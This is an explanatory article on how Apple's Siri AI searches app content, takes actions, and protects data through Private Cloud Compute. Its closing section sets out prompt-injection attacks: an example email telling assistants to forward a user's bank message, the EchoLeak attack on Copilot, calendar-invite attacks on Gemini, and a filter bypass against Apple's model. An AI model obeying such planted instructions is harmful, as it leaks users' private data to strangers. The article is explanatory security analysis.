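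Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026) gives an example using UnicornChat, a sample messaging app. When a user asks for the messages with a friend called Flare "about movies", Siri finds messages that mention film titles.

Similarity of meaning is much less useful for finding a hotel confirmation number, because two numbers that differ by one digit have similar embeddings. It also isn't enough alone to identify who wrote a message. Apple's message format stores the author separately from the text, so Siri could first limit the search to Ana's messages and then rank them by meaning, though Apple doesn't describe the procedure.

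At WWDC 2024, Apple's *Support semantic search with Core Spotlight* (2024) showed developers how to let people search a private, on-device index in natural language. Apple therefore had at least part of the search technology before Siri AI, when it first promised a personal Siri.

### How other apps add their content

Siri AI can search Apple's own apps, including Messages, Mail and Photos, without any effort from the user. If Ana sent her recommendation through another company's messaging app, its developer has to do some work first:

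1. The developer describes each kind of content as an app entity, a simplified record with an identifier and the properties that matter. For a message, these include the text and the author.
2. The developer matches the entity to an app schema, which is Apple's standard description of a common type of content or action. The schema tells Siri that the record is a message and not, say, a calendar event.
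3. The developer adds the entity to the Spotlight index and marks the properties that Siri should be able to search.
4. The app updates the index when content changes and removes entries when the user deletes something.

An app that neglects the last step could leave Siri with an old address or a cancelled booking.

Some collections are too large for the index, change too quickly or exist only on a company's servers. For these, Siri can pass the user's words to the app, which runs its own search and returns the matches. Apple tells developers that they lose semantic understanding this way but keep control over matching. In CosmoTunes, a sample music app, Apple's engineers indexed the playlists and left the songs to the app's search. Big online services will often have to make the same compromise, so Siri's search by meaning is likely to work best on content people keep on their devices.

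Siri also uses a record of what people do in apps. When someone sends a message by tapping in an app, the app can report the action to the system. Apple calls this report an interaction donation. The device keeps these reports in a temporary transcript, according to a WWDC session on advanced App Intents features (Apple, 2026). If a user always messages a certain friend in UnicornChat, Siri might infer that a request to message that friend means using UnicornChat. Siri also uses the reports to recognize that navigation is under way, so it can add a stop to the route. The system may ignore an app that sends too many reports.

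### What Siri takes from the screen

If Ana's message is already open, the user can say "add this restaurant to Friday's dinner", and Siri doesn't have to search for the message. Without help from the app's developer, however, Siri gets little more than the visible text, an understanding Apple describes as "limited to exactly what's in the pixels". In Apple's example, a music app shows an album's tracks but not the artist. Siri can read the track names but can't play a track, and it may not be able to name the artist.

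Developers can attach entities to the parts of the screen that show them, which gives Siri the identity and position of each item as well as its text. Siri can then work out which song "the third one" refers to, and get the artist from the app or have the app play it. Apple provides one method for screens devoted to a single item, such as an open document, and another for screens with several. A third method, for long lists, lets Siri find items that the user has selected and then scrolled out of view.

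Apple warns that if Siri can't interpret the items quickly enough, it may ask for clarification "or play something else entirely". Developers can reduce this risk by supplying a short text description of each item, so Siri doesn't have to fetch the full record.

When Siri handles a request that moves content between apps, such as "email my wife this reply", the messaging app also has to export the reply in a form the mail app can accept. The mail app then either matches the reply to an item it already has or creates a new one. The system passes the content between the apps, so the messaging app doesn't need to be written specifically for the mail app.

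Apple gave developers an early version of this technology in November 2024, 22 months before Siri AI's release. MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* (2024) reported on a new interface in iOS 18.2 that let apps make onscreen content available to Siri. At first, according to Apple's *App Intents updates*, the content had to fit one of Apple's schemas. Apple dropped this requirement in June 2025.

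### How Siri changes the calendar

Developers use the App Intents framework to describe what their apps can do. An app intent represents one action, such as creating a calendar event. Each intent needs a title, the information the action requires, the code that performs it, and a result or an error to send back, according to Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework*. When the developer builds the app, the compiler generates the information Siri needs to discover these actions, as Apple's *App Intents* explains.

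The App Toolbox finds suitable actions among all the apps on the device. Apple says little about how it does this, but the description fits ordinary tool calling, with the toolbox giving the model a short list of functions to choose from. For the Ana request, the model would choose the calendar's update function and specify Friday's dinner as the event and Casa Lucía as the location. The calendar app would then run its own code, so Siri wouldn't have to tap through the app's buttons.

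Apple's *Calendar* documentation lists three actions Siri can take in a calendar app: creating, updating and deleting an event. Its examples of an update are rescheduling a meeting and moving it to tomorrow. Adding a location is presumably also an update, since events have locations. In another WWDC session, Apple showed a user asking how long it would take to drive to an event, and Siri took the destination from the event. After the Ana request, the same follow-up would work only if Siri had put the restaurant in the location field, since a restaurant name in the notes might not be enough.

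Apple trained its language models to recognize schemas, so people can phrase a request however they like, and developers don't have to list the possible phrases. When Apple improves Siri's understanding of a language or dialect, existing apps benefit without new code. Apple's programming tools also check for missing actions. If a developer lets Siri send messages but not draft them, the app won't build, because Siri may need to show a draft before sending.

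Before running an action, Siri decides whether to ask for confirmation. Apple tells developers that this protects people from unintended side effects, "a known risk with Large Language Models". For example, Siri can ask before cancelling an event. It may update a private event without asking but check with the user before changing a lunch with other attendees.

Whether Siri asks for confirmation depends partly on the app's developer. By default, Siri assumes that content is private and may skip the confirmation. A calendar app has to report that an event is shared, and keep that information current, for Siri to take the guests into account. Otherwise, Siri could treat a dinner for ten as private and change it without asking.

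### When an app is not on Apple's list

Apple's *App schema domains* groups the schemas by type of app. Thirteen groups work with Siri: audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders, and a general one for searching and opening content. Eight others work only in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building automations: books, browser, journaling, presentation, reader, spreadsheet, whiteboard, and word processor. In *Shortcut-specific domains?*, a thread on its developer forum, Apple confirms that Siri AI doesn't use these eight.

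The list of schemas covers most of what people asked the old Siri to do, plus much of their personal information. It has no group for banking, shopping, travel or restaurant bookings, so Siri AI can add a dinner at Casa Lucía to the calendar but has no schema for booking the table through an app.

Siri AI works more like the old Siri, with its fixed request types, than Apple's demonstrations suggest. It can understand far more ways of asking and can combine several actions, but it still mostly chooses those actions from a list Apple has drawn up.

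During the beta, a developer pointed out in the forum thread *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* (zulfishah, 2026) that trails, the main type of content in Apple's own sample hiking app, fit none of the schemas. The developer argued that a hiker therefore couldn't ask Siri to compare routes, and asked Apple to let developers define their own groups or to let the model work out what a well-described item is.

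At the question session, someone asked why Apple hadn't chosen a more flexible approach, like the "skills" that developers can write for Claude or GPT in ordinary text. Apple's engineers said they had deliberately traded flexibility for consistency and privacy by using fixed schemas. This reasoning has some merit. If every calendar app uses the same update action, Apple can test it, train models on it and decide when Siri should ask for confirmation, whereas a free-text description from an unknown developer could be vague or misleading. But fixed schemas are less useful to people whose favourite apps do something Apple hasn't planned for.

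Apple's guidance on those apps isn't entirely consistent. An Apple engineer wrote in *IndexedEntity vs CoreSpotlight*, another forum thread, that content without a schema appears in Spotlight's search results but not through Siri. A participant in zulfishah's thread had a different impression after a session with Apple's engineers, that Siri can discover such content but can't take actions outside the schemas. Both could be right if "discover" includes content on the screen, for which Apple has not required a schema since 2025. The table follows that reading.

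| What the developer has done | What Siri AI can probably do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Read the text visible on the screen |
| Attached entities to the screen | Answer more detailed questions about what is on it |
| Indexed content without a schema | Nothing more, although the content appears in Spotlight |
| Added the general search and open actions | Search inside the app and open items |
| Created custom actions | Run them when the user says a phrase the developer has set up |
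| Adopted matching schemas and indexed the content | Find content by meaning and act on it in conversation |

It is unclear how many developers had done the work by late 2026. Apple's documentation lists the schemas but not how many apps use them. At WWDC, Apple named Wayfair and CricHeroes among the apps using its Foundation Models framework, but that framework lets apps run Apple's models for their own features and doesn't let Siri act in them. Developers had 14 weeks between the announcement and the release, and some spent part of that time trying to find out whether their apps qualified. Swiftjective-C's *iOS 27, Your App, and Siri*, a developer's guide to the new system, praises the tools as easy to use but doesn't settle what developers should do if their app fits no schema.

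### Where the request can go wrong

The Ana request can fail at almost any step, and some failures are much easier to notice than others.

Siri may retrieve the wrong message. Ana might have recommended two restaurants, one last week and one last year, and both messages would match the query. She might also have written, "Don't bother with Casa Lucía." Semantic search could rank that message highly because it is close in meaning to a recommendation, so the model has to distinguish advice against a restaurant from advice to go there. If the right message is missing from the index, the model may use the closest match instead of reporting that it found nothing.

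A request may also be ambiguous because the user knows two people named Ana or has two dinners on Friday. Apple says Siri can ask the user to choose from a list of similarly named contacts, and past interactions can help it guess. Clarifying questions make mistakes less likely but also make the assistant more tedious to use. Apple advises developers to use them sparingly.

Missing app support can make Siri seem less intelligent than it is. If Ana used a messaging app that doesn't contribute to the index, Siri can't find her message however good the model is. If the user's calendar app hasn't adopted the update action, Siri can find the restaurant but can't add it to the calendar. Most users have no reason to know which apps support these features, so they will probably blame Siri.

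The model may also choose the wrong action. Asked to "add the restaurant to Friday's dinner", it could create a second event called "Casa Lucía" instead of updating the existing one. If the dinner takes place every Friday, the model must also choose between changing one date and changing them all. Apple's calendar schemas include a setting called "event span", presumably for this purpose, but the user hasn't specified which they want.

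Small error rates compound when a request takes several steps. Suppose, for illustration, that Siri has a 95 percent chance of success at each of four steps: finding the message, picking the restaurant, finding the event and choosing the action. If the errors are independent, the whole request succeeds about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). This is why a system that seems reliable at simple searches can still disappoint at tasks that combine them.

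Users can catch some of these errors when Siri asks them to confirm an action. A user who sees "Casa Lucía" before Siri changes the event may remember that Ana recommended somewhere else, but a user who remembered the name would have had less reason to ask. Developers can also make an action reversible so that users can undo a mistake they notice, but neither measure helps much when a wrong answer is plausible and nobody checks it.

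### What ChatGPT and Gemini can reach

In his MacStories review *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) considers Siri AI's underlying models subpar but credits it with three advantages that "no other company can match": Apple builds it into the device, it has personal context, and it can retrieve data from the apps people use and act in them. His list is a good starting point, but each item needs qualification.

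Competitors can also use personal data. ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past conversations, and accounts that users connect, such as Gmail and Google Calendar. Gemini can use a person's Gmail, Google Calendar, Drive and Photos if they connect them. Much of the data on an iPhone is also stored on servers, so Apple isn't the only company that can access it. If Ana sent her recommendation to a Gmail address, Gemini could find it without Apple's index.

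But if she sent it by iMessage, other companies' iPhone apps can't retrieve it, because Apple doesn't let them read the user's message history or search the shared index. At the question session, Apple confirmed that an app can use the relevant search tool only on its own content, and that apps can't directly run one another's actions. They make their actions available to the system orchestrator, which coordinates them. The ChatGPT app on an iPhone therefore can't do what Siri does in the Ana request, however capable its model is.

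| Source or ability | Siri AI | ChatGPT or Gemini on an iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in Apple's Messages app | Yes | Only what the user pastes or shares |
| Email and calendars | Yes, through supported apps on the device | Yes, through connected accounts |
| Content in other apps | If the developer has indexed it with a schema | If the service offers a connection |
| What is on the screen | Yes, in more detail if the app supports it | Only what the user shares |
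| Actions in other iPhone apps | If the developer has adopted a schema | Not directly, though some connected services allow changes |
| Past conversations with the assistant | Stored for the user to reopen | Stored, and usable as memory in new ones |

The last row may favour Siri's competitors. Apple presents the Siri app as a place to revisit and continue conversations, but its announcement doesn't mention Siri using them to inform new ones. Viticci calls personal context a "built-in knowledge graph about you", which suggests a store of facts about the user, but Apple describes something closer to a very good search of the user's documents. A person who told ChatGPT about a shellfish allergy months ago may get a warning about the octopus place's menu. Siri would have to search for allergies and find this one in a message or note.

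Google makes Android and builds Gemini into it, so it can give its own assistant a similar position on Android phones, and "no other company" is therefore also too broad. Apple's advantage applies to its own devices and comes from letting only Siri search across the content of many apps and run those apps' actions. How useful this access is to someone depends on which apps their friends use to send messages and which developers have adopted the schemas.

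## Private Cloud Compute and its extension to Google's data centres

When Siri AI uses a server model to find Casa Lucía in Ana's messages, the messages have to leave the phone. Encryption protects them on the way, but the server must decrypt them before the model can work on the text. Cryptographers have methods for computing on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for large language models. The text is therefore readable in the memory of a computer Ana doesn't control while the model writes its answer.

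Most AI companies handle this with policies. They promise to restrict who sees the data and how long they keep it, and customers have little way of checking. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to replace as many of those promises as it could with technical limits. The post that introduced it, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, promises that nobody but the user can get at the data. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, repeats the five requirements behind the design. In plain words, they are:

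- Stateless computation: a server uses the data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: hardware and software impose the limits, which don't depend on staff following rules.
- No privileged runtime access: no administrator can log in to a running server and look at the data.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one person's requests.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check all this for themselves.

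### What happens to a request

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, the study whose test results came up earlier, also traces a request through the system. With the server check that Apple describes added, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The device shows an Apple identity service that it is entitled to use PCC. The service knows who is asking, and issues a long-lived token that does not contain the user's identity.
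2. The device trades on that token to get a batch of one-time tokens, each meant to pay for one request.
3. The device checks what software the available servers are running and rejects any server that fails.
4. It encrypts the request so that only a server it has accepted can decrypt it, and attaches a one-time token.
5. A relay that another company operates passes the request on without the user's internet address.
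6. A gateway checks the one-time token.
7. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted reply and deletes the data.

The tokens have a difficult job. Apple pays for the servers, so it wants proof that an eligible device is asking, but it isn't supposed to learn which one. It uses blind signatures, which let Apple sign a token without seeing it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Apple publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple

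m′ = m · rᵉ mod N

where "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. Apple signs this disguised token by raising it to the power d. Because of how the three numbers relate, the result equals mᵈ · r mod N. The device divides out r and has mᵈ mod N, a valid signature on m.

Small numbers can illustrate this, though real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long. Let N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the device chooses the token 5 and the random number 2. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends Apple the remainder after dividing by N, which is 7. Apple raises this to the power d and returns the remainder, 28. The device divides that by its random number to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the token. Apple's records from the signing contain only 7 and 28, but the device later presents 5 and 14. Apple can't match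 them, because a different token with a different random number could also have produced 7.

The relay hides the other obvious clue to the user's identity, the internet address, from Apple's server. The relay's operator receives the address but can't read the request, which only Apple's server can do. This works only if the two companies don't combine what they know. The relay also doesn't remove identifying details from the request itself. For example, "remind my husband Tomás about my scan at St Mary's" identifies someone fairly well without an address.

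### What the device can check

Encrypting a request does little to protect it if the server that receives it runs software that copies everything. Before sending anything, the device therefore requires an attestation, a signed statement of which software the server has loaded. As the server starts up, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. The hardware signs these fingerprints with a key that never leaves it. The device checks the fingerprints against a public log of software Apple has approved and sends the request only if they match.

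The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't quietly remove or rewrite them. In June 2024 the software developer Simon Willison picked out this combination as the most impressive part of Apple's plan. Willison (2024) asked how a company can make sure that a future code change doesn't break its privacy promises. Apple could still write a version of PCC that copied requests, for instance under pressure from a government, but iPhones wouldn't use it until Apple had listed it in the log, where researchers could find it.

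A listing in the log proves that software is public, but someone still has to inspect the software to check that it is safe. Deletion depends on this inspection more than any other part of the design does, because no cryptographic protocol can force a computer to delete what it has read. Users have to rely on the published software containing no instruction to keep the data, and on the server running only that software.

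| Protection | What it prevents | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption to an accepted server | The relay, the gateway or an eavesdropper reading the request | The server that decrypts it |
| Attestation | A server with altered software receiving requests | The hardware that signs the statement, and that it measures everything that matters |
| Public log | Apple running software that no outsider has seen | Researchers finding what is wrong with the software |
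| Relay and blind signatures | Apple connecting a request to an address or account | Apple and the relay operator keeping their records apart |
| Deletion after the reply | Later theft, search or reuse of the data | The software doing what it appears to do |
| No administrator access | Staff reading data while they maintain a server | The absence of some other way in |

### What outsiders have found

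*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* reverse-engineers the software on the user's side. The researchers, most of them at the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt in Germany, worked mainly on a Mac mini with some of Apple's protections turned off, then confirmed on a special research iPhone that iOS 26.2 worked the same way. They published in May 2026, so the software they examined predates Siri AI and the move to Google's data centres.

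Their main finding is that the devices use the protocol Apple describes. The server's answers also never depended on earlier questions, as one would expect from a server that stores nothing, although a server could store a request without ever using it again.

Several details didn't match the documentation. Apple says PCC verifies that a one-time token came from the long-lived token sent with it, but the researchers swapped tokens between two Macs and requests still worked. They could also use a "one-time" token between two and five times. When they overwrote the signature of a long-lived token with zeros, the servers accepted it as long as it came with a valid one-time token, even though Apple's published source code contains a check for this.

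These lapses mostly weaken Apple's defences against people who abuse a free service, and it is hard to see how they would expose anyone's messages. One finding does concern privacy. Each one-time token includes a number that should be random, but Apple derives it from the long-lived token and a second value, called a salt:

number = SHA-256(long-lived token, salt)

SHA-256 is a standard fingerprinting function, so anyone who holds the long-lived token, the salt and the one-time token can repeat the calculation and link several requests to one another. That wouldn't reveal a name, but if one of the requests contains a name, the others can be tied to that name too. Apple limits the risk by giving all three only to the server that handles the request. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* reports that Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but did not change the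 protocol or the checks.

The unchecked signature also matters because the source code Apple published suggested a check that the live servers didn't apply. Apple publishes only part of the code, and researchers can't compile it to confirm that it produces the program Apple runs. They can inspect the compiled programs and run the server software on their own Macs in Apple's Virtual Research Environment, but reading a compiled program is slow.

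The researchers found that the device decides in the background whether to use PCC, doesn't tell the user, and offers no setting to use only the on-device models. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the Mac, while summarizing a text, turning it into a table and drafting a smart reply to an email went to the servers. The researchers also write that turning on Apple Intelligence sends all of a person's emails to PCC for summaries, but they contradict this by also listing Mail's automatic previews as a feature that runs on the device.

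To test the server model that AFM 3 Cloud has since replaced, the researchers built a chat program on Apple's private interfaces and asked it thousands of exam questions between December 2025 and early March 2026. When allowed to reason step by step, the model scored between the figures Apple had published in 2024 and 2025 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was ahead by 16.7 to 22.8 percent, depending on the comparison. On a harder version of the exam, Apple's model sometimes got stuck in a reasoning loop and gave no answer, after a median wait of 22 seconds. It did better on a test of racial bias that used identical résumés under different names. It declined to choose between them, and when the researchers forced it to, it always picked the first one listed, whatever the name.

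### A hole in the attestation

Drinor, a researcher at the security firm Sentry, used Apple's Virtual Research Environment to find a more serious flaw. It was in the program that sets up a PCC server as it starts. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who could supply the server's configuration could plant files with full system privileges and make the server send its activity logs elsewhere. Apple paid a $150,000 bounty.

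Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* lists the information exposed in the logs: which app made a request, the type of work involved, identifiers, the length of the prompt and how long the server took, but not the text of any prompt. The tests did not involve Apple's production servers, and Apple has fixed the flaw. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), describes the possible attacker as someone "in a privileged network position", so not just anyone on the internet could have exploited the flaw.

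But PCC is supposed to protect against people in privileged positions. The attestation covered the approved software but not the stored files that could change how it behaved, so the planted files didn't show up and the server would have passed an iPhone's check. Apple's decision to let outsiders run the software worked as intended, since someone found the flaw and was paid for it. The flaw also shows how much PCC's security depends on exactly what the fingerprints cover.

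Apple also commissions a narrower check, a quarterly audit by outside accountants of how it sets up and verifies PCC's servers and protects the information in them. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services. The most recent report on Apple's list in July covered the year to 30 April 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced it would use Google's data centres.

### Moving into Google's data centres

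Until 2026, Apple designed the chips in Private Cloud Compute's servers, wrote the operating system and ran the data centres. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia processors in Google Cloud instead. Apple says its five requirements haven't changed, but it has had to meet them with other companies' equipment.

| | Apple's data centres | Google's data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | Apple silicon | Intel CPUs, Nvidia GPUs |
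| Isolation of data in use | Apple's hardware and software | Intel TDX and Nvidia Confidential Computing |
| Hardware behind the attestation | Apple's | Google's Titan chip, with other vendors' hardware |
| Physical control of the machines | Apple | Google |
| Approval of PCC software | Apple | Apple |

Cloud companies normally run a customer's software in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The host software that manages the server can usually read the virtual machine's memory. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) prevents this by encrypting that memory with a key inside the processor, so the host can read only scrambled data. Nvidia's version extends the protection to the graphics processor, where most of the model's computation runs. The industry calls this confidential computing. Google's Titan chip checks that the machine starts up with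 the right low-level software.

Apple doesn't consider that sufficient. Software outside the virtual machine can sometimes work out what is happening inside by measuring side effects, such as how long an operation takes. Apple therefore requires that outsiders be able to inspect everything on the server, from the firmware (the permanent software inside a chip) and the host software to the programs that run the model. Ordinary cloud customers can't inspect the underlying machine in this way. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes, from Google's side, how Google and Apple wrote the host software together and made it open source.

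Apple added further measures inside the virtual machines. A separate process handles incoming network data first, so an attacker can reach less with a malicious message. The software that runs the model restarts often, which limits how long an intruder could stay. The keys that decrypt requests are in a separate virtual machine, isolated from data sent by outsiders.

Google also has physical possession of the machines, and someone could tamper with one before it is installed. Apple addresses this with an append-only record of all the Google hardware in PCC. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires hardware from at least two independent vendors to attest to the software, so a single malicious or defective security chip should not be enough to pass off altered software as genuine.

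Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports on a June talk by Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, who ranked cloud AI systems on four levels. Level 0 relies on policy, and Level 3 adds defences against side effects and hardware tampering while requiring little trust in the cloud company. Apple devised the scale, and its own system unsurprisingly does well on it. Converge Digest concludes that the expansion "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud".

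Google can't install its own version of Private Cloud Compute, because an Apple device accepts only software that Apple has signed. But users now depend on Intel and Nvidia to have built their memory protection correctly, and on Google to keep intruders away from the machines. The two-vendor rule applies to the proof of which software is running. Nothing in Apple's description suggests a second layer of memory encryption in case Intel's or Nvidia's fails.

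In 2025, the security firm CENSUS evaluated confidential graphics processors in cloud servers, though not Apple's system, and found that attestation basically worked. But outsiders could not verify the firmware at the root of the process, and the signing method concentrated trust in the vendors. Apple's use of a second vendor reduces that concentration, but Apple can't inspect another company's chip as fully as one it designed.

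In June, Apple described the system as "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It promised to publish the software, to let researchers test live servers through its bounty programme, and to update its security guide later in the year. InfoQ (2026) noted in July that Apple was still running its own servers alongside Google's, and that nobody had disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved or how much capacity Apple had reserved.

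Users get some notice in certain apps that Google's servers are involved. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data*, reported in July that Apple had begun asking permission before a feature used Google Cloud. According to Cult of Mac, the prompt appears when users generate shapes in Apple's office apps and Freeform, or images in apps like Pages. This is a little odd because Apple says its own image model runs on Apple chips, and the reports don't establish whether these features use PCC. They also don't mention a prompt for Siri. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a developer on Apple's forum asked what users can find out about where a particular request was processed. This is a fair question because the system chooses the location for them.

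### What Apple keeps, and the new opt-in

Apple's promise that PCC deletes requests does not cover records Apple may keep elsewhere. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, in the version that applied in July 2026, states that by default Apple stores transcripts of what people ask Siri and may review some of them, without tying the transcripts to the person's Apple Account. That version predates iOS 27, so it describes the old Siri and may not apply to Siri AI.

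Since 14 September, people who turn on Siri AI also see a screen headed "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", with the choices "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) quotes the screen's explanation that the company would collect people's text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve Siri and Apple's foundation models. Apple had asked a similar question before, and Miller reports that it collects the same kinds of data as in the past but will now train its foundation models on them.

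AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026) calls the new setting a reversal, which it is for people who opt in. Apple's June statement that it doesn't train on private data can still be true of the models it had trained by then, and of everyone who chooses "Not Now". But Apple can no longer say without qualification that it doesn't train on user interactions, because it can now use some personal data to train its next model, as OpenAI has long done for ChatGPT.

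Siri AI also makes the choice matter more than it did when people mostly used Siri to set timers. If Siri's answer about the restaurant quotes Ana's message, a record of the conversation may contain her words without her consent. People may also read such records. Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, for those who opted in before iOS 27, reviewers could see related details such as the names of contacts and installed apps, but only Apple employees could access the audio. Apple could also store requests made through the ChatGPT extension in Siri. According to an AppleInsider passage quoted in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models* (Tsai, 2026), the new policy refers to "review personnel", and it is unclear whether that includes outside contractors.

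People who change their minds can withdraw permission in the settings, as AppleInsider's *How to make sure that Apple won't use your Siri AI data* explains. A commenter whom Tsai quotes points out that iOS 26 had one switch for all of Apple Intelligence, while in iOS 27 people have to turn off each feature separately. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Klosowski (2026) grants in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* that Siri has become far more powerful and arguably more useful, but says this "comes at the cost of deeper access". Apple has also merged Siri with Spotlight, so someone who pulls down the screen just to look for an app is now using Siri too.

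### How ChatGPT and Gemini differ

Citing OpenAI's and Google's policies as of February 2026, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* states that ChatGPT and Gemini store people's chat histories and use what they type to improve the models. Both companies have offered settings to turn off the use for training, so the main difference from Apple is that their users have to opt out, while Apple customers don't have to do anything to keep their data out of training for Apple's models.

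Stored conversations let an assistant remember details such as the shellfish allergy, but hackers can steal the conversations and a court can order the company to hand them over. PCC's servers avoid this kind of risk.

Google has a counterpart to PCC, Private AI Compute, which it launched in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on data from people's devices in a sealed part of Google's cloud. The Hacker News (2025) quotes an outside assessment that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing user data, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Apple's public log would make such a decision visible. *OpenPcc* (2026), a research paper on building a similar system from standard parts, calls Google's privacy claims difficult to verify because Google publishes neither the source code nor the finished programs. The paper describes Apple's design as the state of the art.

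In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a protected memory that lasts between requests and works across all of a person's devices. If it works as described, Gemini could use a record of the allergy stored on Google's servers without Google's staff being able to read it. PCC's rule against keeping data makes this kind of memory difficult to offer, because a PCC server starts each request with only the data the device has just sent.

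## Hostile instructions, mistakes and emotional dependence

Private Cloud Compute keeps other people from reading Ana's messages on a server, but it can't stop Siri from passing them on. An assistant that can search someone's mail and send messages can leak that mail if a stranger manages to give it instructions. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) points out that encryption doesn't prevent this, because the assistant already has permission to read the data.

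### How an email can give orders

A language model receives the user's question and the messages Siri has found as a single stream of text. Developers train models to obey the user and treat everything else as material to work on, but this behavior is learned and sometimes fails. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in something the model will read, a technique researchers call prompt injection.

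Suppose a stranger emails a user a list of good restaurants and includes a sentence near the end telling AI assistants to forward the latest message from the user's bank to a certain address. The user never opens the email. A week later, they ask Siri to collect the restaurant tips people have sent them. The search finds the stranger's email because it is about restaurants, and the model reads all of it. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task and nothing stops the mail app from sending, the bank's message goes to the stranger, while the user sees only a list of restaurants.

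The theft requires an assistant that can read private data, read content from untrusted people, and send information out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If an assistant lacks any one of these abilities, the attack achieves much less.

| What the assistant can do | The worst a hostile email could do |
|---|---|
| Read private data and strangers' content, but not act | Give the user a false answer |
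| Read private data and act, but not read strangers' content | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Read strangers' content and act, but not read private data | Make it send spam or take other unwanted actions |
| All three | Send private data to a stranger |

Siri AI has all three, and much of its appeal comes from combining them. An attacker would want the same personal data that EMARKETER counts as one of Apple's two advantages. NowSecure's *what appsec teams need to know about app intents siri ai* (2026) warns companies that Siri can now retrieve information from their apps and act in them without the user opening them. NowSecure sells security services for mobile apps, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but Apple described the same abilities at WWDC.

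Willison had worried about this combination well before Siri AI existed. When Apple postponed the personal Siri in March 2025, he guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that security was part of the reason. Rockwell later explained the delay in terms of quality and architecture, so Willison's guess remains unconfirmed.

### Attacks on other assistants

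Attacks of this kind have worked on commercial products. Sullivan cites EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search a company's email and documents. In 2025, security researchers showed that a single email could make Copilot leak private information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. EchoLeak was one demonstrated flaw, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

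The same year, the researchers Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair attacked Google's Gemini through emails and calendar invitations. An attacker would send an invitation containing instructions, and Gemini would read them when the user asked about the week's events. The researchers worked through 14 scenarios, including deleting appointments and operating the heating and windows of a connected home. They rated 73 percent of the threats they analyzed as high or critical, a measure of severity rather than of how often attacks succeeded. After they reported the attacks, Google added defences, and the researchers lowered their ratings to between very low and medium.

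Researchers have attacked Apple's software too, though not Siri AI. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes a test of the language model that Apple ran on devices before AFM 3. RSAC, which runs a large annual security conference, combined two techniques to get past Apple's filters and the model's own training. It tried the attack with 100 random prompts, and 76 attempts succeeded. Because the sample was small, the true success rate could plausibly be between two-thirds and five-sixths. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million Apple customers were using apps vulnerable to the attack.

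Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 but didn't publish details of the changes, according to AppleInsider's *on device apple intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques*. AppleInsider calls the flaw theoretical because nobody had found criminals using it, but the attack worked three times in four in testing. The test covered apps that pass text to Apple's model, so it doesn't establish how often a hostile email would succeed against Siri AI, which uses newer models and can do much more once an attack succeeds.

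### What protects Siri AI

Apple's clearest public statement on prompt injection is its advice to app developers at WWDC, as reported in NowSecure's *ios 27 security* (2026). Apple used Willison's trifecta but broadened its last part from sending information to any action with outside effects, which would include deleting a file or making a payment. It told developers that attackers could get around defences that work only most of the time, and that only deterministic controls, which always apply the same rule, provide guarantees anyone can audit.

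If a filter catches 99 percent of hostile emails and an attacker sends 100 that differ enough for the filter to judge each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A rule that the user must tap a button before the mail app sends anything to a new address would stop all 100 unless the user approved one.

It isn't clear how far Siri AI follows this advice. Siri decides when to ask for confirmation before an action. A hostile email can't change that decision if ordinary code makes it, but if a language model is involved, the email might influence the confirmation along with the rest of what the model does. Frequent confirmations also lose their value as people get used to approving them.

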